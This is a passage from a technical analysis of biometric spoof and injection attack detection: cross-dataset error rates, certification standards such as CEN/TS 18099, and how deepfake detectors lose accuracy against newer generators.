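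Large pretrained models can also have high error rates on unfamiliar datasets, even though they learn general visual features from enormous numbers of images before being trained to detect spoofs. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) left 24 such models unchanged and trained only a thin final layer on one of four standard spoofing datasets. They measured error as the average of APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for guessing. InternViT-6B, the best model on familiar data, averaged 1.6% error on the dataset it was trained on and 32.0% on the other three. DeepPixBiS, a much smaller network designed for spoof detection, averaged 3.4% and 43.1%.

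Detectors did less badly in a test with a new kind of fake. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, ordered 28 stretchy nylon masks from an Etsy seller, each printed with a face. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to film people and mannequins wearing the masks, then ran five published detectors on the images. None of the detectors had been trained on nylon masks. When people wore the masks over their faces, the best detector had an equal error rate of 1.95%. Most detectors did worse when the mask was stretched over the back of someone's head, perhaps because hair makes the shape less regular. That arrangement produced the worst average in the study, 28.40%.

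Each detector came in four versions, trained on different selections of public datasets. For the detector that averaged 28.40%, the standard deviation across versions was 32 percentage points, so at least one version must have done very badly and another quite well against the same masks. Whether an unlisted attack succeeds can therefore depend on details of the training data that no certificate records.

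### Separating new attacks from new cameras

The fall from 99% to 52% may not be due to unlisted attacks alone, because a different dataset also has different cameras, lighting, rooms and people. The four datasets that Lorenz and colleagues used all consist of printed photos and replayed videos, so most of the rise in error from 1.6% to 32.0% must come from something other than a new broad type of attack. Some of it may come from attacks made with different printers or screens, which FIDO would count as separate species.

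In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed the same four datasets to 16 language models that can process images, and asked each model to rate how likely a face was to be genuine. They did not train the models in spoof detection, so the models had not been fitted to a list of attacks. One of them, InternVL3-8B, still had an average error of 9.2% on one dataset and 47.3% on another, so some datasets are evidently just harder than others.

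Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also trained a small classifier on that model's outputs, using one dataset at a time. Error on the training dataset fell from 31.3% to 16.2%, but error on the other three rose from 33.4% to 36.0%. The classifier seems to have learned mostly about the dataset rather than about spoofing.

Error rates can depend mostly on which people are in the training and test sets. Entrants to LivDet 2013 did so badly on images from one scanner, made by Crossmatch, that the organisers investigated. Their own benchmark algorithms had an equal error rate of 41.28% on the same images. The organisers then redrew the division of people between training and test 1,000 times, keeping the same scanner and fake-fingerprint recipes, and the average equal error rate fell to 9.92%. An unlucky selection of genuine users had caused most of the errors. Ghiani and colleagues left the original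 results out of their review.

The two effects can be separated with some simple notation. Let E(a, c) be the share of attacks of type a that a detector accepts under recording conditions c, which include the camera, the lighting and the people. Then:

- Effect of a new attack = E(new attack, old conditions) − E(old attack, old conditions)
- Effect of new conditions = E(old attack, new conditions) − E(old attack, old conditions)
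- What a typical cross-dataset test measures = E(new attack, new conditions) − E(old attack, old conditions)

The nylon-mask study measured each detector's error only on a new attack under new conditions. If the researchers had also filmed some printed photos with the same iPhone, readers could tell how much of that error was due to the nylon and how much to the phone.

LivDet 2015 comes closest to isolating the effect of a new attack, because the organisers tested familiar and unfamiliar materials on the same scanners. Ghiani and colleagues set the threshold of three leading algorithms so that each rejected 1% of genuine prints, and averaged the share of fakes they accepted:

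| Scanner | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar materials | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | 5.05% | 16.00% | 11 |
| Biometrika | 21.38% | 32.43% | 11 |
| Green Bit | 42.17% | 50.83% | 9 |
| Digital Persona | 48.70% | 53.83% | 5 |

Unfamiliar materials raised the acceptance rate of fakes on every scanner, by 5 to 11 percentage points, and tripled it on the Crossmatch scanner. But the differences between scanners were larger. The same three algorithms accepted 5% of familiar fakes on the Crossmatch and almost half on another scanner. The Crossmatch fakes came from a partly different set of recipes, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap. Still, an experiment that changed the material and the scanner together could easily have made the material's effect look several times larger than it was.

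How much this matters depends on the product. The iBar 600E that iBeta tested has a built-in camera that an attacker cannot swap. For such a device, cross-dataset results probably overstate the danger, although lighting and users will still vary. A liveness check that runs in a phone's web browser is more exposed, because the attacker chooses the phone and the room and can keep trying combinations until an ordinary printed photo gets through. If the laboratory tested only one or two phones, it may have missed this weakness even if its letter lists the right attacks.

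### How much broader training helps

The worst figures come from detectors trained on a single dataset, which a serious vendor is unlikely to do. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the gap in their own results to training on one source and to leaving the pretrained models unadapted, and they regard their scores as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Feng and colleagues removed both handicaps. They compared 15 pretrained models, retrained the best one in full on three of the four standard datasets, and tested it on the fourth. Its average error over the four combinations was 7.63%. When they trained it on only two datasets, its error was 8.29% on one of the remaining datasets and 12.11% on the other, where some earlier methods had exceeded 30%. The best system in their comparison, which combines a vision model with a language model, had an error of 1.33% after training on three datasets,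 but it is about 35 times as large, which makes it harder to run on a phone or at a door.

Another approach is to concentrate on genuine faces. Fakes differ from one another in endless ways, whereas genuine faces have more in common, so a detector might learn what a live face looks like and reject everything else. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, built a detector on this principle. It converts an image into a vector z and measures how far z lies from a learned reference point c for genuine faces:

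d = ‖ z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖ ‖

The distance d runs from 0 to 2. Training pulls genuine faces to within about 0.5 of the reference point and pushes fakes beyond about 1.6. The detector then treats a large distance as evidence of an attack, whatever its type. On datasets held out of training, DINOFAS had an average error of 9.09%. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained it only on synthetic data, the average error was 21.41%, still the lowest among the methods they compared.

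DINOFAS is not a model of genuine faces alone, because it needs labelled fakes to learn which images to push away. Nor does its result show that the approach beats ordinary training, since Feng and colleagues report a lower error on the same four datasets with a more conventional method. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the teams chose their thresholds differently:

| Study | Datasets used for training | Error on unseen datasets | Data used to set the threshold |
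|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | One | 47.7% | Validation images from the training dataset |
| Lorenz and colleagues | One | 32.0% | Development images |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three | 9.09% | Validation images |
| Feng and colleagues | Three | 7.63% | The test images themselves |

The last column matters because Feng and colleagues set the threshold where the two error rates were equal on the test images, which required knowing which images were fakes. A vendor has to fix the threshold before the new attacks arrive. If a new camera slightly raises every face's suspicion score, a detector may still score fakes higher than genuine users but reject half of those users at the old threshold. An error rate calculated at the ideal threshold does not reflect this problem. The equal error rates for nylon masks and ASVspoof have the same limitation.

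The benchmarks with three training datasets also test mostly for new conditions, because the held-out dataset again contains prints and replays. They show that broader training helps a detector cope with an unfamiliar camera. Better evidence on unfamiliar types of attack comes from the 5% of new materials that got past the best LivDet entries in 2017 and 2019, the four voice-faking methods that the ASVspoof winner detected easily, and the 1.95% for nylon masks. Detectors generalize to some attacks they have never seen. But Mix 1 and S10 show that they can do much worse when a family of materials or methods is missing from training, and a user may not know which family is missing until somebody attacks with it.

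### Does any of this show decay?

None of these experiments followed one detector over time. The error rate in LivDet rose from 4.75% to 27.02%, but the two figures come from different algorithms trained on different images. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues write that systems validated on one generation of attacks routinely do worse on the next, but they offer this as a reason for their research and do not measure it.

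A detector that accepts glue fingers would have accepted them on the day it passed its test. Its certificate has not decayed in that sense, because the claim that attackers with a given budget would fail was already false, though the test hadn't revealed it. Attackers learn more over time, however. Once somebody discovers that glue works and others hear about it, a weakness that had cost the owner nothing begins to cost money. Nylon masks had presumably been fooling some detectors before Manasa and colleagues bought theirs, but readers of their paper now know where to order one.

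To measure how fast this happens, a laboratory would have to keep a copy of the certified version and test it every year against newly discovered recipes and some of the original ones, using the same device and similar subjects. The original recipes would serve as a control. If the detector also did worse on those, the cause would be the testers, the subjects or the lighting, and the laboratory could subtract that effect before attributing the rest of the decline to the new attacks.

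A buyer can ask for a test that covers more varied species. Such a test could have exposed a weakness to glue, which was available at the time, but even the most careful test cannot cover a fake that nobody could yet make.

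## Attacks that bypass the sensor

An attacker who controls the device can use an injection attack, which skips the sensor and feeds forged data into the system behind it. A spoof-detection result can then be correct but irrelevant to whether the attacker gets in.

### Where forged video enters

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks a new customer to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or a short video. Software checks the document, checks that the selfie shows a living person, and compares the face with the document's photo. Some providers rely on software alone. Others have an employee review doubtful cases or every recording, or conduct the check over a video call. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the future international standard 25456, describes five such arrangements.

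In all five, the customer supplies the camera. The recording goes from the camera to the operating system of the phone or computer, then to the bank's app or web page, and then over the internet to a server, which usually does the checking. At an airport gate, the authorities control the whole chain. In a remote check, the camera and the phone or computer belong to the person being checked, and ISO/IEC concedes that the app cannot be sure its data came from a trusted camera.

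The draft sorts injection methods into two categories. An attacker can substitute a false camera that the app accepts as real, or replace the real camera's recording as it passes through the system. A false camera is easier to install on a computer than on a phone.

The injected video may be a deepfake, prepared in advance or generated live, or it may be real. Filip Stiglic of the biometrics company Innovatrics pointed out in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* that attackers can inject ordinary footage of people filmed without their knowledge.

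### How a correct certificate can miss the attack

ISO's framework for spoof detection lists nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. The European Committee for Standardization's specification for testing against injection is *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). Its introduction explains that the ISO/IEC 30107 series deals only with the first point, where someone presents something to the sensor. Injection attacks bypass the sensor and happen at the second point. A product that stopped all 900 fakes in its test therefore keeps its attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of 0%, no matter how many accounts criminals open with injected video.

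A provider can still run its spoof detector on injected video, but the video contains fewer signs of an attack. When an attacker plays a deepfake on a phone screen in front of a camera, the recording contains flaws from the generator as well as moiré and glare from the screen. An injected deepfake has only the generator's flaws. An injected recording of the real victim has neither, and a detector that classifies it as a living person is doing what it was trained to do.

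Good spoof detection may encourage injection. Carta, whose papers on injection ISO/IEC cites, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best liveness checks easily recognise a video on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. If so, a bank that sees fewer masks and replayed videos after buying a certified product does not necessarily face less fraud.

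The gap is wider for a liveness check in a web browser than for a device like the iBar 600E, which an attacker would have to tamper with on the owner's premises. Even if both products have letters from the same laboratory with the same level and the same 0% result, the iBar's letter will cover far more of the attacks a criminal could try.

In Germany, the video calls that health insurers used to identify patients proved vulnerable despite official approval. In August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, announced that its researcher Martin Tschirsich had defeated six video-identification services. Tschirsich used open-source software to alter the picture of an identity document and got into a test subject's electronic health record. Even a perfect detector of fake faces would not have stopped him, because the forgery was in the document. Gematik, the agency that runs Germany's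 digital health network, barred insurers from using the method until providers could prove they had fixed the weakness. Banks, which have a different regulator, continued to use video identification.

### From the first warnings to a test

Injection attacks were known well before anybody could test for them. ISO/IEC cites several official documents that recognised injection as feasible, including 2021 rules for remote identity checks from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics examined it the same year, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

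Generative video then made the attack easier. Attackers who injected video used to need footage of the victim that happened to suit the check. Now face-swapping software can put the victim's face on an attacker who follows the on-screen instructions, and other programs can animate a single photograph. The attacker also no longer needs a new mask for each victim. Experts at the association told Biometric Update that once an attacker can get manipulated data into a system, they can repeat the process at volume.

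The cover sheet of CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) shows that the specification had reached its tenth working draft by January 2024. CEN approved it that October and published it in November. Laboratories now often cite a 2025 version, but that date seems to come from national reprints rather than a revision. DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is a German translation of the 2024 text, and the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), contains the English original. CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years and planned to ask its members for comments after two, so a revision may follow.

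CLR Labs in France certified a product from Unissey in late 2024, soon after CEN published the specification, according to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026). iBeta opened its injection testing in June 2026, 19 months after publication. ISO/IEC circulated the first draft of its own standard, based on CEN's text, in April 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, gives 2027 as the planned date for the finished standard.

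In the United States, the change came through NIST's rules for services that verify identity online. The fourth revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, August 2025), added requirements on injection attacks. In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those rules, turned the part on identity proofing into criteria that an assessor can check. But Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that certificates under the previous revision are unaffected, and that their holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to meet the new criteria. A service that passed the old assessment in February 2026 could therefore go without an injection check until early 2029.

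A European test appeared between three and four years after the official warnings of 2021. iBeta began offering a test after about five years, and an international standard will take about six. For a customer of that hypothetical American service, the delay would be nearly eight years. Throughout that time, laboratories could issue accurate letters about masks and photographs, but those letters would not cover attacks that bypass the sensor.

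The amount of fraud in the meantime is much less certain, because most of the figures come from companies that sell protection. A buyer's guide by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, which also profiles vendors and laboratories, forecasts 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028. It also predicts over 4 billion checks for injection a year. When Biometric Update reported the forecast, it described the 4 billion checks as attacks, which is about 13 times the number of attempts the guide forecasts for 2028. None of these numbers measures how many attacks succeed.

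### How a laboratory tests for injection

In a spoof-detection test, testers try each kind of fake many times and calculate a rate. An injection test is closer to a security audit: they look for a way in and then judge how hard it was to find. The figures below are from ISO/IEC's first draft, which Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence describe as similar to the European specification in many key respects.

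The laboratory begins with a document called a security target, which lists what the product protects, the threats it should resist and the defences it has. Testers then consider two things separately:

- The injection attack method is the way of getting data into the system. Defences against it include detecting a false camera or a modified phone.
- The injection attack instrument is the data itself, such as a deepfake. Defences against it include looking for visual flaws and asking the user to do something unexpected.

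Instruments made in the same way belong to one species, as in spoof detection. An attack type is a combination of a method and a species, and the laboratory must select at least ten attack types.

| Level | Species of forged data | Methods of injection | Time for the evaluation | Attacks the product must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | 2–3 person-days, or the developer's own assessment | Up to 19 points |
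| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | All practical attacks |

At the top two levels, testers must include methods and species that the security target does not directly list. This improves on FIDO's spoof-detection test, where the vendor receives every recipe in advance.

The testers first try to inject something simple. If no method works in the time allowed, they don't have to make the forged faces. A product can therefore pass without being tested on how well it recognises deepfakes. If someone later finds a way to inject deepfakes, perhaps after an update to the phone's operating system, the certificate provides no evidence about whether the product will detect them.

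This may be acceptable to a buyer who only wants to know whether the whole system stops attacks. David Yambay of iBeta told Biometric Update that it does not much matter which part of a system stops an attack, as long as something does. But the buyer would need to know which part stopped it to judge how long the result is likely to last.

If an attack gets through and the testers can repeat it at least once, it counts as a vulnerability, and they do not calculate an APCER. One repeatable success is a reasonable basis for failing a product, since an attack on software that works twice will probably work again. The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions to check that the product does not reject everybody. The draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them, which is a generous allowance for a bank with many customers.

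### Points for difficulty

A product can still pass if testers find a vulnerability. The testers give the attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product and access to the victim's biometric data it requires, and for how closely anybody supervises the check. They score the effort of discovering the attack and of repeating it against a real target, then add the two scores. An attack with 30 to 39 points counts as Substantial, and one with 40 or more as High.

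Suppose a team of experts in different fields needs more than 25 days to develop an attack and then almost as long to repeat it, using specialized equipment and a product that is moderately hard to obtain. Public information and a photo from the internet are enough for the rest, and nobody is watching. Under the draft's scoring tables:

- Discovery = 10 (time) + 7 (expertise) + 2 (equipment) + 2 (access) = 21
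- Repetition = 8 (time) + 6 (expertise) + 4 (equipment) + 2 (access) = 20

The total is 41, so a product that this attack defeats can still pass at the Substantial level. ISO/IEC classes such a weakness as residual risk. The developer may also keep the laboratory's report private, so a buyer may never learn that the testers defeated the product.

Suppose somebody writes a program that lets one proficient person repeat the attack within a day. The points for repeating it fall from 20 to 11. Even if the points for discovery stay the same, the total falls to 32, and the unchanged product would now fail.

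Yambay told Biometric Update that the points system makes the test "a little bit future proof" for this reason. The system lets a laboratory account for better tools without rewriting the standard, but it helps the owner of an existing certificate only if somebody scores the attack again. Allgrove, speaking for the testing laboratory Ingenium, said in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* that the assurance from an injection test fades and that tests need to be repeated regularly. Ingenium sells such tests, but the scoring rules support the point.

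### What an injection certificate leaves out

CEN excludes presentation attacks, so a buyer of a remote identity check also needs a presentation attack test. It also excludes attacks at other points in the system and evaluation of the product's cryptographic implementation, including the secure chips that store secret keys. A product can therefore pass without anyone having examined how it protects its keys, even though, according to ISO/IEC, defences against the method of injection usually depend on cryptography.

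Two products advertised at Level 2 may have passed tests of different difficulty, because labs number the levels differently. iBeta calls Substantial "Level 2" and High "Level 3", as the ISO/IEC draft does, but Ingenium and CLR Labs have reported High results as "Level 2".

Laboratories also receive less complete oversight for injection testing than for spoof detection. The NIST programme that accredits iBeta covers tests based on ISO standards, so it does not yet extend to injection, according to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence. France's national accreditation body, however, has accredited CLR Labs for tests under CEN's specification.

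Even with these gaps, the European test provides more evidence than a FIDO certificate does. FIDO's version 4.1 addresses injection only for remote identity checks. For those, the vendor must document its protections and the laboratory must verify that the documentation meets the requirement, but the laboratory doesn't have to attempt an injection. The document check would not reveal a defence that sounds sensible but doesn't work. FIDO says that future drafts may add penetration testing.

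### Checking the source of a recording

A provider can also try to verify where a recording came from, so that it doesn't have to recognise a forgery. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists authenticating biometric sensors and protecting the channels between devices and servers among its countermeasures to injection.

In device attestation, the phone uses a secret key in its hardware to prove to the server that it is genuine and running unaltered software. In signed capture, the device also cryptographically signs the recording, so any later change invalidates the signature. A better face generator does not weaken either defence, because neither depends on how the face looks. The provider has to trust instead that attackers cannot extract the key and that the device signs the recording before anybody can replace it. If the app signs whatever video the operating system supplies,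 it may put a valid signature on a forgery.

The safest place to sign a recording is inside the camera. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that this is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and that many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. A bank that required it today would have to turn away customers whose cameras can't sign. If the bank accepted unsigned recordings from those customers, attackers would avoid the requirement by claiming to have the same kind of camera.

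A signature also cannot show that the camera filmed a living person. An attacker can still point a perfectly secure phone at a mask or a screen. Signed capture therefore returns attackers to the methods that spoof-detection laboratories test, which makes the laboratories' certificates relevant again.

When a camera cannot sign its images, software can look for evidence that the camera is fake. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on metadata from genuine sessions to assess the camera's behavior rather than the content of the picture. Innovatrics compares physical measurements from the phone with the pixels in the image. Realistic faces alone will not defeat these methods, but both methods depend on attackers being unable to imitate a real phone's metadata or measurements.

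The remaining option is an unpredictable challenge. The user may have to turn their head or read out a phrase, or the screen may shine coloured light on their face in a random order. An attacker who prepares video in advance has to guess the challenge. If the server chooses among N equally likely sequences and the attacker has prepared r of them, the chance that one of them matches is r/N. With only "left then right" and "right then left", one prepared video works half the time. ISO/IEC suggests more than a hundred possible orders. Five different movements in random order give 120, which cuts the chance to 0.8% per attempt, or about 4% over five attempts.

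An attacker with live face-swapping software can make the requested movements themselves while the software adds the victim's face. They don't have to guess, so increasing N doesn't help the provider. The defence then depends on the software being too slow or leaving visible errors. In April 2025, ISO/IEC's draft still described live forgeries as usually having many detectable defects, and recommended challenges that expose them, such as unusual angles of the face or an object passing in front of it. Developers of face generators are trying to remove those defects.

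## How detectors fare against newer generators

A detector that recognises forgeries by their defects will miss more forgeries as generators improve and the defects disappear. Researchers measure this effect by training a detector on fakes from older generators and testing it on fakes from newer ones. These detectors are research models, not certified products, but both learn from examples in the same way.

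### One detector and two generations of deepfakes

Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute used two versions of Barrington and colleagues' DeepSpeak dataset. Each version has over ten thousand webcam videos, genuine and fake, of about 200 people. Version 1.1 contains face swaps and lip-sync fakes, which change only the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Version 2.0, from April 2025, uses different software for both and adds avatars, which are videos animated from a single photograph. Richings and colleagues estimate that the two generations of software are about six months apart.

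In their detector, an image-recognition network examines up to 50 frames of a video, then a second network examines how the frames follow one another. The researchers trained one copy of the detector on each version and tested both copies on both versions, always using videos of people who did not appear in the training set.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos accepted |
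|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 95.8% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 94.5% | 97.8% | 75.8% |

When the older detector was tested on the newer fakes, the share it accepted rose from 1.3% to 35.8%. The share of genuine videos it rejected rose only slightly, from 2.7% to 4.2%. A bank running this detector would get few extra complaints from honest customers, so it would probably learn of the problem from its fraud losses.

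Richings and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 98.1% to 69.5%, but accuracy depends on the mix of genuine and fake videos in the test. Their figures for version 2.0 are consistent only if about 17% of the test videos were genuine, but by their own count 57% were. AUROC and the share of fakes caught do not depend on the mix, so they are safer measures.

### Why the threshold fails before the ranking

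The detector's AUROC fell by 9.5 percentage points, but the share of fakes it caught fell by 34.5. A simple model shows how the second number can fall so much faster. Suppose that the suspicion scores of genuine videos follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of fakes follow the same curve with mean m. If t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

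- Share of fakes caught = Φ(m − t)
- AUROC = Φ(m/√2)

Suppose the old fakes have m = 4 and an engineer sets the threshold halfway, at t = 2. The detector then catches 97.7% of fakes, rejects 2.3% of genuine videos and has an AUROC of 0.998. If a better generator halves the difference, so that m = 2, the AUROC falls only to 0.921, because a typical new fake still scores higher than almost every genuine video. But the new fakes' scores are centred on the threshold, so the detector misses half of them.

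The engineer could lower the threshold to 1. The detector would then catch 84.1% of the new fakes but reject 15.9% of genuine users. The engineer would also need labelled examples of the new fakes to choose that value well.

### How much of the loss is progress

Version 2.0 has different people and recordings as well as newer fakes, and either change could have made the older detector perform worse. Testing the newer detector on the older videos helps to separate the two effects. That detector caught 97.8% of the older fakes, as one would expect if older fakes are easier to detect, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the genuine videos in version 1.1. Better generators cannot explain those rejections, because the genuine videos were made without a generator. The detector must have learned something about how genuine videos look in one collection that did not hold in the other.

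AUROC fell by 9.5 points in the forward test and by 5.3 in the reverse test. If changing datasets lowers AUROC equally in both directions, it accounts for 5.3 of the 9.5 points, and the newer fakes account for the other 4 or so. This estimate is crude. Richings and colleagues think that the variety of version 2.0 makes a detector trained on it generalize better, in which case the reverse test understates the effect of changing datasets.

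Avatars make up 51% of the fakes in the version 2.0 test set, and version 1.1 has none. The older detector could have produced the overall result by catching every face swap and lip-sync fake and missing about 70% of the avatars. The whole decline could therefore come from a type of attack that was missing from its training, rather than from better versions of familiar types. Richings and colleagues give a single catch rate for all types, so their figures don't show whether this happened. When they plotted the features the older detector extracted, the avatars lay between genuine videos and face swaps. They call this weak evidence that exposure to each type matters.

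The cause makes little difference to a company that has already installed a detector, because new people, new cameras and new fakes will all arrive together. It matters to anyone who wants to use the 34.5 points as a forecast, because another six months might bring two new types of fake or none.

### A decay factor of 0.54

One pair of datasets cannot show whether a decline continues. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate its course by arranging six public datasets in order of release, from July 2018 to February 2024. In each simulated month, they trained a detector on a small batch of images, mostly from the newest datasets then available. They regularly tested it on the datasets it had already seen and on later ones. They did this for 618 combinations of model, training method and settings.

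The detectors could still recognise old fakes, with the best combination averaging an AUROC of 0.915 on the datasets seen so far. On future datasets, however, the averages for the main combinations ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves its own signature, and that a detector cannot learn to recognise future signatures from a fixed training set.

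They also estimated how quickly any remaining skill disappears. If A₁ is a detector's AUROC on the next unseen dataset and A₂ its AUROC on the one after that, then:

decay factor = (A₂ − 0.5) / (A₁ − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 leaves only the part of the AUROC that is better than guessing. The average factor was 0.54, so the detectors lost nearly half of their advantage with each step. If the same factor applies every time, the AUROC after k further steps is:

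0.5 + (A₁ − 0.5) × 0.54ᵏ

A detector that starts at 0.95 would fall to about 0.74 after one step, 0.63 after two and 0.57 after three, by which point it would be nearly useless.

The starting value of 0.95 is hypothetical, though. The best AUROC any of the 618 combinations achieved on the next dataset was 0.594, which the formula reduces to 0.515 after three steps. Nobody has shown that a detector that starts strong loses its advantage at the same rate as one that starts barely above chance. The estimate is also fragile because it divides by A₁ − 0.5, which was never more than 0.094 and usually much less. When the divisor is 0.02, a random error of 0.01 in either AUROC can change the ratio by half or more.

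Steps also cover different lengths of time. More than two years separate the first two datasets, while others appeared within months of each other. The formula therefore cannot give a certificate an expiry date, even if the factor is right.

The experiment's design probably also exaggerates the decline. Fontana and colleagues chose models small enough to run on a phone, and larger ones tend to generalize better. Their datasets begin with face-swapped videos and end with images generated entirely by Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, so the detectors had to learn a different task along the way. The fifth dataset also contains images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used for the sixth, yet detectors trained on the fifth had an AUROC no higher than 0.594 on the sixth. Differences between the datasets can explain that result, but a unique signature for each generator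 cannot.

### Release date or type of forgery

If age itself makes a detector less effective, newer fakes should be harder to detect even when everything else stays the same. Biswas (2026) came closer to testing this in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, which tested a detector trained on face swaps against fakes from 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. The genuine images all came from the same source, which removes one of the problems in the other two studies.

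Newer generators were somewhat harder to detect, with a correlation of −0.30 between release date and AUROC. A correlation of that size could easily be chance, since there were only 21 generators. The type of forgery mattered far more. The published AUROCs average 0.91 for face swaps, 0.64 for faces animated by someone else's movements or speech, and 0.63 for entirely synthetic faces. The detector scored 0.47 on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync program from 2019, and 0.93 on FaceDancer, a face-swapping program from 2023.

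Biswas expected detectors to become less trustworthy over time, but found that they did not. The study measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability of forgery that a detector reports and the actual share of fakes. Its correlation with the generator's release date was 0.30, and fell to 0.01 after Biswas controlled for AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates that generator's fakes from genuine images. This result does not show that newer fakes are as easy to detect as old ones, because it holds fixed the ability that Richings and colleagues saw decline.

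The figures weakly suggest that detectors perform worse on newer generators. Among the 15 generators that did not swap faces, the average AUROC was 0.70 for those released before 2022 and 0.575 for the later ones. The face swaps show no such trend. Perhaps a detector's performance declines more slowly on the type of fake it was trained on than on others, but 15 generators are too few to establish that.

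Biswas's results also suggest that a company might not notice the decline from the detector's own output. When the detector separated fakes well, with an AUROC above 0.85, the probabilities it gave after calibration on familiar fakes were off by 0.03 on average. When its AUROC was below 0.60, they were off by 0.45. A reviewer who examined only the cases the detector scored as uncertain would miss many of the worst mistakes, because the detector had rated those fakes as probably genuine.

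### A benchmark that follows the calendar

Detectors do less badly against newer generators when they are large and their owners keep training them. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) orders 36 image generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and divides them into nine groups of four. A detector trains on the first group and is tested on the second, then trains on the first two and is tested on the third, and so on. The genuine images always come from the same four sources, so most of any decline in performance should be due to the generators.

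In a follow-up, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared four pretrained image models on this benchmark:

| Model | AUROC on generators already seen | AUROC on the next four | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 94.6% | 4.7 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 98.2% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.4% | 88.8% | 6.6 |
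| ResNet-50 CLIP | 92.0% | 85.1% | 6.9 |

With longer training and repeatedly compressed images, like those on social media sites, DINOv2 reached 97.4% on the next four generators, far above the near-chance results of Fontana and colleagues. The models were mostly larger than theirs, and by the end they had trained on images from 32 generators. Much of any signature a generator leaves evidently resembles the signatures of earlier generators.

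The losses were uneven, too. The largest came when detectors were first tested on a group dominated by Stable Diffusion. Most earlier generators on the list were generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by competing against a built-in detector. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A smaller drop came two groups earlier, when the first diffusion models of a similar design appeared. A constant decay factor describes this pattern poorly, because a detector may lose little over several releases and then a great deal when the method of generation changes.

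In the original benchmark, DINOv2 had a higher average AUROC than ViT-L CLIP on the next four generators (94.2% against 92.0%) but lower accuracy (84.1% against 85.3%). A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked the model that made more mistakes at its actual threshold.

AI-GenBench retrains the detector after each group of generator releases, so it measures the loss over one group but not the loss for a detector that goes three years without an update. Its newest generator dates from August 2024. *AIGI-26* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out that such scores reflect the generators that existed when the dataset was built.

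More recent figures suggest that the one-step loss has stayed about the same. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector called FOX and tests it on 33 generators. Its average AUROC was 96.1% on all 33 and 93.4% on the 14 released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. These figures imply an average of 98.1% on the 19 older generators, so the loss was 4.7 points. By the same calculation, one of the four other detectors compared lost about 10 points and another lost nothing.

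### Unchanged detectors on three years of posts

The closest thing to a record of how detectors perform without updates comes from social media. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected images from X posts that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, the site's system for adding corrections. They selected 10,866 images that the notes and an AI model identified as AI-generated, and an equal number of real photographs posted with false captions. They then ran published detectors on the images without retraining the detectors or changing their thresholds.

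| Detector | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

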